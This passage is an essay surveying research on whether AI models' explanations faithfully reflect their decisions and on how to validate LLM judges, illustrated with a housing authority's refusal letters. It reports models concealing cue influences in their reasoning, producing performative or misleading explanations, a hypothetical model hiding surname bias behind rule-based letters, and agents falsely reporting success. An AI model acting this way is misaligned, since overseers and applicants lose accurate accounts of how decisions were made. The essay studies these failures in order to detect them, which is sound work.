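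Many decisions are easy to predict without an explanation, so the test needs a baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show an observer a case, the model's answer and a similar case, and ask what the model will answer in the second. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

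NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. In 1,000 predictions, the observer would make 140 mistakes instead of 200, which is 30% fewer. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the observer.

Letter A should score about 0. Letter D should help if the model follows the rules, because the observer can work out that a family with $90,000 in assets and a suitable home will also be refused. If the model refuses by surname, the same letter will wrongly lead the observer to expect approval once this family has dealt with both grounds for refusal. Identical letters can therefore get opposite scores depending on how the model decided, a difference that a method based only on the letter's text could not detect.

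Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The second case in each pair usually came from real records and differed from the first in at most two facts. Five smaller models acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with NSG between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have reached an NSG of only 77.8%, still far above the 35.6% that its explanations achieved.

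Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

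That example, which suggests a hidden bias, wasn't typical. In the income data, changing education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. Most of the failures seem to happen because it's hard to describe how the model weighed relevant facts.

An explanation might also help simply because it is a sensible argument for the answer, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

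| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small. Other models' explanations delivered roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of what NSG rewards is good reasoning about the case, which any capable model can supply. An authority that wants to know how much its explainer reveals about itself should look at the difference between the columns.

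The score also depends on the observer and on how the evaluator chooses the other cases. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and LLM judges predict answers to yes-or-no questions. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weak judge and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more answers without explanations. Explanations written after the answer helped as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it.

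### Facts the decision needed, and facts that were enough

A refusal letter usually names particular facts, and "we refused you because of your assets" can mean two different things. It can mean that the model would have decided differently if the assets had been lower, which makes them necessary. It can also mean that the assets would have led to a refusal whatever else was in the file, which makes them sufficient. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measure both by experiment:

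necessity of a fact = share of trials in which changing it changes the decision

sufficiency of a fact = share of trials in which keeping it and masking the others preserves the decision

The difference matters for the family because there are two independent grounds against them. The table compares the model that follows the rules with the one that refuses based on surname, assuming that a masked fact never causes a refusal.

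| Fact | Rule-following model: necessity | Rule-following model: sufficiency | Surname model: necessity | Surname model: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Home | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Surname | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the authority tested only necessity, letter D would look unfaithful for both models, because lowering the assets alone doesn't change the decision while the family owns the home, and removing the home alone doesn't change it while the assets are too high. Testing sufficiency distinguishes the two models. Judging a letter on necessity alone would therefore be a mistake whenever a refusal has several grounds.

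Pawar and colleagues gave eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families two tasks. In one, the model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisers using 18 facts about the client. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four suspicious passages, such as a request for illegal advice. In both, it ranked the three factors that it said had influenced it most.

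In the adviser task, the rank correlation between a model's ordering of factors and their measured scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. In the risk task, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In about 58% of the adviser responses, some factor the model hadn't listed scored higher than the lowest-scoring factor it had listed. This happened in 26% of the risk responses for necessity and 9% for sufficiency.

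The 58% figure makes the problem look worse than it is because it comes from comparing the highest of up to 15 scores with the lowest of three. Each score is also based on only three trials, so chance alone would produce some of these cases. On average, the three listed factors had a necessity score of 0.58, while the three strongest unlisted ones had 0.56. The models mostly named influential factors but left out others that mattered about as much. A letter that did the same would be a bit like letter C.

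More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its factors. In the adviser task, it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of responses with reasoning switched off and 40% at high effort. In the risk task, the figure fell from 25% to 3%. Its ranking of the factors improved less steadily.

### Influences that go unmentioned

The most worrying omissions are influences that the housing authority would want to know about but that nobody listed as a possible factor. Researchers test for these by planting a cue that should not decide the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions the cue in cases where it does decide the answer. For the authority, the cue might be a caseworker's note in the file saying that they have a bad feeling about the family.

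Turpin and colleagues made this method well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased models with cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct options or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but never appeared in their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

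*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint's influence at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. These rates are uncertain because it isn't always clear whether a passing reference to a hint counts as acknowledging its influence. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 chains of thought gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

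Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, though the answers may have omitted it along with much else. Either way, an applicant would not learn of the influence, because the authority sends out the letter and not the reasoning behind it. An authority that keeps the reasoning can at least check it for influences that the letter leaves out.

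Explanations that a model writes only after it has answered can be much worse. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told small models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four tested models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

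*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the caseworker's note might prompt the model to look more closely at the family's assets, and the assets might then decide the case. A letter that cited only the assets would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabricated reason, but the authority would still want to know that families with a hostile note get a closer look than families without one.

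Mayne and colleagues raise the more practical problem that these tests yield a result only when the planted cue changes the model's answer, which happens less often with stronger models. The tests will therefore yield fewer results as models improve, even if the models' explanations are no more faithful.

### Training explanations to reveal influences

If an evaluator can measure how well explanations predict behaviour, developers can train on the measurement. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they include a cue, such as the user's opinion. The model answers both versions, and a second model reads the chain of thought from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to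 state how the cue affected it. Training then makes the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

With this method, the simulator could detect 87% of cue-driven answers from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on one set of logic questions, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt helped much less.

The training doesn't stop the model from following the cue. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband had saved for himself, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model answered that it wasn't wrong and argued that it was a minor matter. After training, it reasoned that most people would think it was wrong, said it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and gave the same answer as before. This is progress for an authority, because an auditor who reads the second version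 can see what needs fixing.

The gains didn't extend far beyond the kind of influence used in training. Hase and Potts combine detection and false alarms into one score:

score = √(share of influences detected × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Training Qwen3-235B raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues that pointed towards an answer. Separate training on cues that pointed away from an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, raised the score only from 53% to 57%. With more varied changes to the question instead of cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative.

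A housing authority could probably train its model to disclose the influence of caseworkers' notes, but it couldn't assume that the model would then disclose the influence of surnames. Siegel and colleagues also warn that a model trained on any such measure could learn to be faithful except where human annotators would disapprove of its real reasons.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

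A long chain of thought looks like a record of deliberation, but sometimes the model could have given the same answer at the start. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They looked for it in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B by trying to work out the final answer from partial chains of thought in three ways:

- A probe, a small program trained on the model's activations (its internal numerical states), predicted the answer from those states.
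- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose immediately.
- A monitor, another language model, read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

If the probe and forced answering succeed long before the monitor does, the answer was available inside the model while the text still read as if the question were open.

This happened often on MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to recall what a historical term meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

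The probe and the monitor improved at more similar rates on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared how quickly each became more accurate as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in these rates was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so the text kept pace with the model's internal state on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that some of its reasoning was performative even on hard questions.

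DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered about half as often per step in the confident responses as in the others. Passages where it does so are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but the researchers found no consistent link between when a model wrote such a passage and when the probe's prediction shifted.

Applying three exact rules to a housing file is probably more like the easy questions than the hard ones. If the authority's model writes a page of reasoning before it refuses the family, much of the page may have had no effect on the outcome. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text accurately describes how the model decided. A page written after the model had settled on a refusal isn't causally faithful, but it could still describe the decision accurately. The probe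 can't show whether it does, because it detects only what the answer will be, not why.

### Self-consistency or inner process

Almost all of these tests compare a model's outputs with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness to the model's inner process. A model's explanations could fit its decisions perfectly even if it produced both in a way the explanations don't describe.

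Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, uses the SHAP method to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. The score runs from −1 to 1. If the surname contributes heavily to the refusal but hardly at all to the letter, the score falls. They claim only that CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's inner workings than comparing answers does. SHAP also relies on the model's outputs, so it doesn't measure the model's process directly.

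Looking inside the model for evidence is difficult. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the model reused its internal record of the expert's suggestion when it wrote its explanation. In the most promising case, a pattern in the activations predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and altering that pattern changed what the model was likely to write. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with the expert's choice. One result in a fourth model passed this control, but it is hard to interpret because the interventions differed in size. Eftekharizadeh leaves open whether the explanations draw on the real cause.

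There is no accepted standard for deciding which test is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. It calls validating them an open problem.

The best reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is that an overseer mainly needs to predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues base their measure on this principle. If the authority can predict from the letters how its model will treat the next thousand families, it can find unlawful patterns and give applicants advice that works. It can do most of its job without knowing whether the letters also describe the computation inside the model.

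This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the choice of test cases crucial.

 

Suppose the model follows the rules for 99% of applicants but refuses the other 1%, who share a surname, whatever their circumstances. Its letters always cite the rules. If an observer predicts 80% of decisions correctly without the letters and 99% with them, NSG is 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95. This is an excellent score, even though the letters mislead every family with that surname. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. To catch this model, the authority would have to include pairs of files that differ only in the surname and report those results separately.

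## Validating and combining the methods

A housing authority that uses a boilerplate detector has to test the detector as well as the letters. It can compare the detector's classifications with the judgments of a few hundred people, but a detector can score well on that comparison by reacting to style, or because the test set makes the answers easy to guess.

### When a verdict should stay and when it should change

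Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit changes only the style, and it must change when an edit alters what the judge is meant to assess. For a boilerplate detector, rewording letter D while keeping both grounds should leave the verdict unchanged, and removing the grounds should change it.

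If J(x) is the verdict on text x, and Tx is the edited text, then

S = P(J(x) = J(Tx)) for edits that should not change the verdict

R = P(J(x) ≠ J(Tx)) for edits that should change it

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. R counts any change in the verdict, so a detector that called letter D boilerplate and the version without grounds substantive would get a perfect R score. An authority should therefore also check that the verdict changes in the right direction.

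A single number can't replace S and R. A detector that passes every letter has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, though neither assesses the grounds. If a judge gives scores, moving its pass mark can also raise S and lower R, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore set every judge's pass mark themselves, so that S was at least 0.90, and then compared R.

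One study tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific statements claimed more than the evidence supported. One kind of edit extended a finding from one river basin to all basins, and another removed a word such as "may". Three people, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, decided whether each edit made the claim stronger.

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered (R = 0.319). The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. All seven were small or inexpensive models, so the best judges may be more sensitive. Judges may also be more sensitive to a missing ground for refusal, which is a bigger change than a missing "may". But Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with grounds for decisions. When the decision was correct, Llama-3.1-70B passed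 98% of the complete explanations but caught only 11% of the incomplete ones.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer judges on both harmless and harmful edits to answers. On school maths problems, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right verdict on at least 96% of the original answers and changed it after fewer than 1% of harmless edits. They detected only 41% to 68% of the edits meant to make an answer worse. Language models wrote and checked those edits, so some may not have made the answer worse. Switching the model that wrote them changed the detection rate by 7.5 points on average.

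### Labels that surface features give away

Suppose the authority asks a model to write 500 letters with full reasons and 500 generic ones, and labels each letter by the request that produced it. If the letters with reasons are longer and contain more figures, a program that counts digits can reproduce most of the labels. Because of this problem, called label leakage, a detector's agreement with the labels is poor evidence that it can identify the grounds for a decision.

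Chen and colleagues looked for leakage in public datasets for testing judges and reward models. Their programs used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given two responses to the same prompt, a program had to pick the one labelled as better, so guessing would score 50%.

| Label set | Accuracy from surface features alone |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
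| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The abstract gives this range, 55% to 67%, for five public sets. The paired test covers only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates responses one at a time. The leakage is moderate, and accuracy on RM-Bench is close to chance. In a set built by some of the same researchers, where the labels followed directly from how each item was made, surface features predicted the labels with 99.6% accuracy.

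Controlling for length alone doesn't solve the problem. RewardBench tried to remove the usual advantage of long answers but overcorrected, so choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

Chen and colleagues propose reporting the room that a label set leaves for a real skill:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − surface-only agreement

Both terms are corrected for chance. If the difference is near zero, even a very high score on the set is little evidence about the detector.

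### A matched test set for refusal letters

A better test set would use pairs of letters that differ only in whether the grounds are present. Letter D has 34 words, three sentences and two dollar amounts. So does this invented partner:

"We have refused your application after a full review. Your file records assets of $130,000 and an income of $48,000, and we considered both with care. Each figure formed part of our overall assessment."

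A count of words or amounts can't separate the two. But a detector might still learn to look for "full review" or "with care", so the authority also needs to vary the style separately. *RM-Bench* (2024) does this by producing good and bad answers in three styles each and comparing every combination. Two styles are enough to show the idea:

| | Plain style | Formal style |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds stated | 1 | 2 |
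| Grounds missing | 3 | 4 |

Comparing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 measures S, while comparing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 measures R. The hardest comparison is between a letter that gives grounds but is written in the style the detector scores low, and a letter that gives none but is written in the style it scores high.

The authority could build such a set in five steps:

1. Choose refusals that were correct, so that the detector can't score points by spotting wrong decisions.
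2. Write all four versions of each letter, matched for length, register, layout and number of figures.
3. Have several caseworkers, with the rules and the file but no information about how each version was made, decide whether the grounds are present.
4. Drop any kind of edit on which they often disagree. Chen and colleagues required at least 75% agreement.
5. Run a surface-only program on the finished set. If it does much better than guessing, rewrite the letters.

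The human labels are necessary because edits meant to be harmless often change a sentence's meaning. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make their own claims. In one batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought that 67% had changed in meaning. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 11%.

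These pairs test only for missing grounds, so a detector could score perfectly on them and still pass every letter like B, which has a false ground. The authority should add letters like B and letters like C, which has only one of the two grounds, and report the results for each group separately.

### How many flags are right

Even a fairly good detector produces many false alarms when boilerplate is uncommon. Suppose 10% of the authority's letters are boilerplate, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the good letters. Of 1,000 letters, it flags 80 of the 100 boilerplate ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. So only about 47% of its flags (80 of 170) are correct.

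With π for the share of boilerplate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Share of letters that are boilerplate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 2% | 14% |

A test set that is half boilerplate therefore makes the detector look far more useful than it will be in practice. Tools that check for fabricated citations have the same problem. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) calculated in *HALLMARK* that if 2% of citations were fabricated, only about 16% of flags from the best of the 13 independent tools they compared would be right.

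The ratio d/f determines how much a flag should raise the odds that a letter is boilerplate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows that when predicting violent crime, if only 3% of people go on to offend, this ratio must be at least 32 for half the flags to be right. The housing detector's ratio is 8. For 90% of its flags to be right when 10% of letters are boilerplate, it would need a ratio of 81, so it would have to flag fewer than 1% of good letters.

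*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing between judges by their balanced accuracy. Here it is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, regardless of how common boilerplate is. This score is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't predict how much of the caseworkers' time the flags will waste.

The raw flag rate is also a misleading estimate of the problem. The detector flags 17% of letters when only 10% are boilerplate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction. With p for the share flagged,

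estimated share of boilerplate = (p − f) / (d − f) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The authority has to estimate d and f from letters that people have labelled. In one worked example by Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels were enough to estimate the true share to within about 5 percentage points.

The correction becomes unstable when d and f are close, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines. If d were 0.30 and f were 0.20, a one-point error in the flag rate would move the estimate by ten points. The same paper warns against applying one calibration to several models, so the authority should label a new sample whenever it changes the explainer.

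### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) shows why consistent verdicts aren't enough for an authority to trust a judge. Four judges checked performance reviews and career statements written by language models against yes-or-no rules. Each checked every text 90 times and gave a reason each time. On average, the verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

Shergadwala then extracted the number, quotation or assertion from each reason and grouped the ones that were nearly identical:

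reasoning stability = runs in the largest group / all runs

Stability was above 90% for rules about finding particular items, such as project examples, and ranged from 35% to 83% for rules about tone and style. It was only 19% for a rule limiting reviews to 200 words, where a judge would repeatedly reach the same verdict but give a different word count each time.

The word counts are a clear failure because at most one of them can be right. The results for tone and style are less worrying, since two different phrases can both show that a text is encouraging. Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything it can verify and judges only for the rest. So a program should compare $130,000 with the limit, even if a judge nearly always gets that comparison right.

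The authority can run a version of this test by giving its judge the same letter ten times and asking it to quote the ground for refusal. If the judge always passes letter A but quotes a different phrase each time, it probably hasn't found a ground.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that judges with very repeatable verdicts were often strongly biased by an answer's position in the prompt. It also found that raw agreement overstated chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 points. If caseworkers rate 90% of letters as good, a judge that passes every letter agrees with them 90% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement is zero. Some judges moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge's rank elsewhere is a poor substitute for a test on the authority's own letters.

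### A harness for testing judges

Authorities don't have to build such tests from scratch. RAND, a US research organisation, offers a free tool called the Judge Reliability Harness. It edits sample texts, lets a person accept, change or reject the edits, and then runs a judge on the edited texts (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, *Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026).

| Test | Edit | What the verdict should do |
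|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewrite the text so that it breaks the rubric | Change |
| Format | Change blank lines, spaces or indentation | Stay the same |
| Paraphrase | Reword it without changing the meaning | Stay the same |
| Length | Make it longer or shorter with the same content | Stay the same |
| Repetition | None | Stay the same |

The label-flip test measures sensitivity. The RAND tool came out months before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured this in judges. Their contribution is better seen as the pairing of S and R, with people deciding which edits should change the verdict.

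Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none that was reliable on all of them. On label flips, the judges gave the expected verdict an average of 63% of the time on one harmful-content benchmark and 50% on another. These figures are rough because each benchmark contributed only about ten texts. A judge that gets five out of ten right could have a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

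The other scores are also easy to misread, because they measure whether a verdict was right, not whether it changed. On student essays, judges gave the expected score 35% of the time after one of the layout changes and 37.5% of the time on unaltered copies, so the layout change probably explains little of the low accuracy.

Human review was especially important for long records of AI agents at work, where people had to correct 14 of the 16 that a model had altered to include a violation. For refusal letters, the authority would probably need caseworkers to check every test item that involves more than one rule.

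### Why more judges may not help

Suppose the authority runs a second detector, with the same error rates, on the 170 letters that the first one flagged. If the two make independent mistakes, the second flags 64 of the 80 boilerplate letters and 9 of the 90 good ones. About 88% of the letters flagged twice are boilerplate, but the authority catches only 64% of all the boilerplate instead of 80%. If the second detector makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it flags all 170 letters again.

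Language models used as judges tend to be closer to the second case. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes from repeated runs of one model. A small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Correlations between the errors of repeated Qwen runs were at least 0.94. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. The authority should therefore measure how often its judges fail on the same letters before it pays for a panel.

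Giving a judge the relevant source material can improve its accuracy more than switching to a more expensive judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three judges found unsupported claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, only a little better than guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge with the source therefore did better than the most expensive one without it, which cost at least ten times as much. In another experiment in the paper, the most relevant tenth of the source was enough to find nearly as many errors as the whole source. For refusal letters, this suggests giving the judge the applicable rules and the relevant pages of the file.

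Combining different kinds of check is more promising. Kim and colleagues had a program check citations against databases and send only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two stages together caught 99% of the fabricated citations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. When the same model ran the whole check with the program as a tool, it caught just as many fabricated citations but wrongly flagged 43% of the real ones. It tended to flag a citation as soon as one lookup found nothing. The 3.7% figure is a best case, because the team developed the program alongside the benchmark.

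### The methods compared

The table below combines study results with inferences about the housing case. Entries on what a model could learn are inferences unless marked as measured.

| | Wording rules | Reference checks | Judges | Recourse test | Tests on the deciding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | The letter, and sometimes an archive | The rules, the file and the correct grounds | The letter, and preferably the rules and file | A decision function and the facts cited | Access to run the model on many changed files |
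| Catches | Missing facts and repeated wording | False, missing or badly combined grounds | Vague text, and false grounds if it has the rules | Letters that leave the person refused after acting on them | Influences that the letter omits |
| Misses | False reasons | Whether the model acted on the grounds | Many missing grounds | Padding, unless it also checks precision | Influences that nobody tests |
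| Cost | Almost nothing per letter | High if people write each reference, low if a rule engine does | At least one model call per letter, plus human labels | One model call, then cheap computation | Many model runs per case |
| Could a model learn to satisfy it? | Very easily, by copying figures | With difficulty, though it might list every rule | Easily, if the judge is weak (measured) | Yes, by citing every fact | Yes, for the influences used in training (measured) |
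| Letters it passes | B, C and D | D | D, often C, and B if it lacks the rules | D | B or D, depending on how the model decided |

A small trained program can check cases much faster than a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used one to detect AI agents that wrongly reported success. The program took about a millisecond per case on an ordinary processor, while a judge took about four seconds. When each flagged 10% of cases on one benchmark, the program caught 72% of the false reports and the best judge caught 13%, though half the program's flags were false alarms. An authority with thousands of labelled letters might get a similar speedup, but it would need to retrain the program when the rules or the explainer changed.

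### Which checks to run first

Researchers have measured many of the steps below separately, but none of the studies tested a whole sequence, so the order is an inference.

#### An executable rule system

If the authority has a rule engine, it should use it to compute every ground for refusal before the model writes anything, since Arunkumar's small models did best with such a list. Once the letter is written, a program can compare the letter's claims with the list and the file, then run the recourse test on the cited facts and check their precision.

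If a letter fails, the explainer can rewrite it, and a caseworker should see it if the rewrite also fails. An LLM judge is useful here mainly for checking clarity and tone. Wording rules can confirm that the letter includes the appeal notice.

If the engine stops at the first failed test, the letter can give the assets as the reason for the refusal and add that owning the home would also have led to one. The letter would then be faithful to the engine and still warn the family about the second obstacle.

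#### Written rules without code

The authority should first ask whether someone could turn the rules into code. The three housing rules would take an afternoon, apart from deciding what makes a home suitable. Where coding isn't practical, a sensible order would be:

1. Use wording rules to reject letters that contain no rule or no fact from the file.
2. Give a judge the rules and the file, and ask narrow questions about each ground. Also ask whether changing exactly the cited facts would lead to approval. Not all of Arunkumar's judges answered that question reliably, so the authority has to test its own on matched letters first.
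3. Send flagged letters to caseworkers, along with a random sample of the others. Without that sample, the authority can't estimate how much boilerplate the judge misses.

Another option is to write several letters and keep the best. Zhao and colleagues had models produce 16 responses to each case and used their reward model to choose one. This raised the share of responses with complete grounds from 51.0% to 60.7%. Choosing with a similar reward model trained only on whether decisions were right raised it to 59.5%, so labels for complete grounds added little in this use.

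If the explainer will revise its explanation using the judge's feedback, the judge must see the rules the explainer was given. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of feedback loop on instructions that a program could verify. Feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Simply asking the model to revise its answer raised the share to 87%.

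#### A discretionary decision by a model

When a model decides under a loose standard, with no exact list of grounds, the biggest risk is a convincing letter that hides the real reason. The authority should test the model's decisions before it relies on any letter. It can run pairs of files that differ only in a surname, a caseworker's remark or another fact that shouldn't matter. For a baseline, it can run each file several times and with harmless rewordings. If the decisions change more than in the baseline, the authority should fix or withdraw the system, because better letters would make the problem harder to see.

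If the decisions hold up, the authority should next test whether the letters help an observer predict the model's decisions on other files, including borderline ones. A program can then check the figures in each letter against the file, and a caseworker can judge whether those facts justify the decision. Before telling an applicant what to change, the authority should rerun the model several times on the file with those changes made. If the model approves the changed file only seven times out of ten, the authority shouldn't promise approval.

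Even if the authority tries 300 randomly chosen surnames and no decision changes, as many as about 1% of all surnames could still affect decisions, at 95% confidence. To find a bias against one particular surname, the authority has to test that surname.
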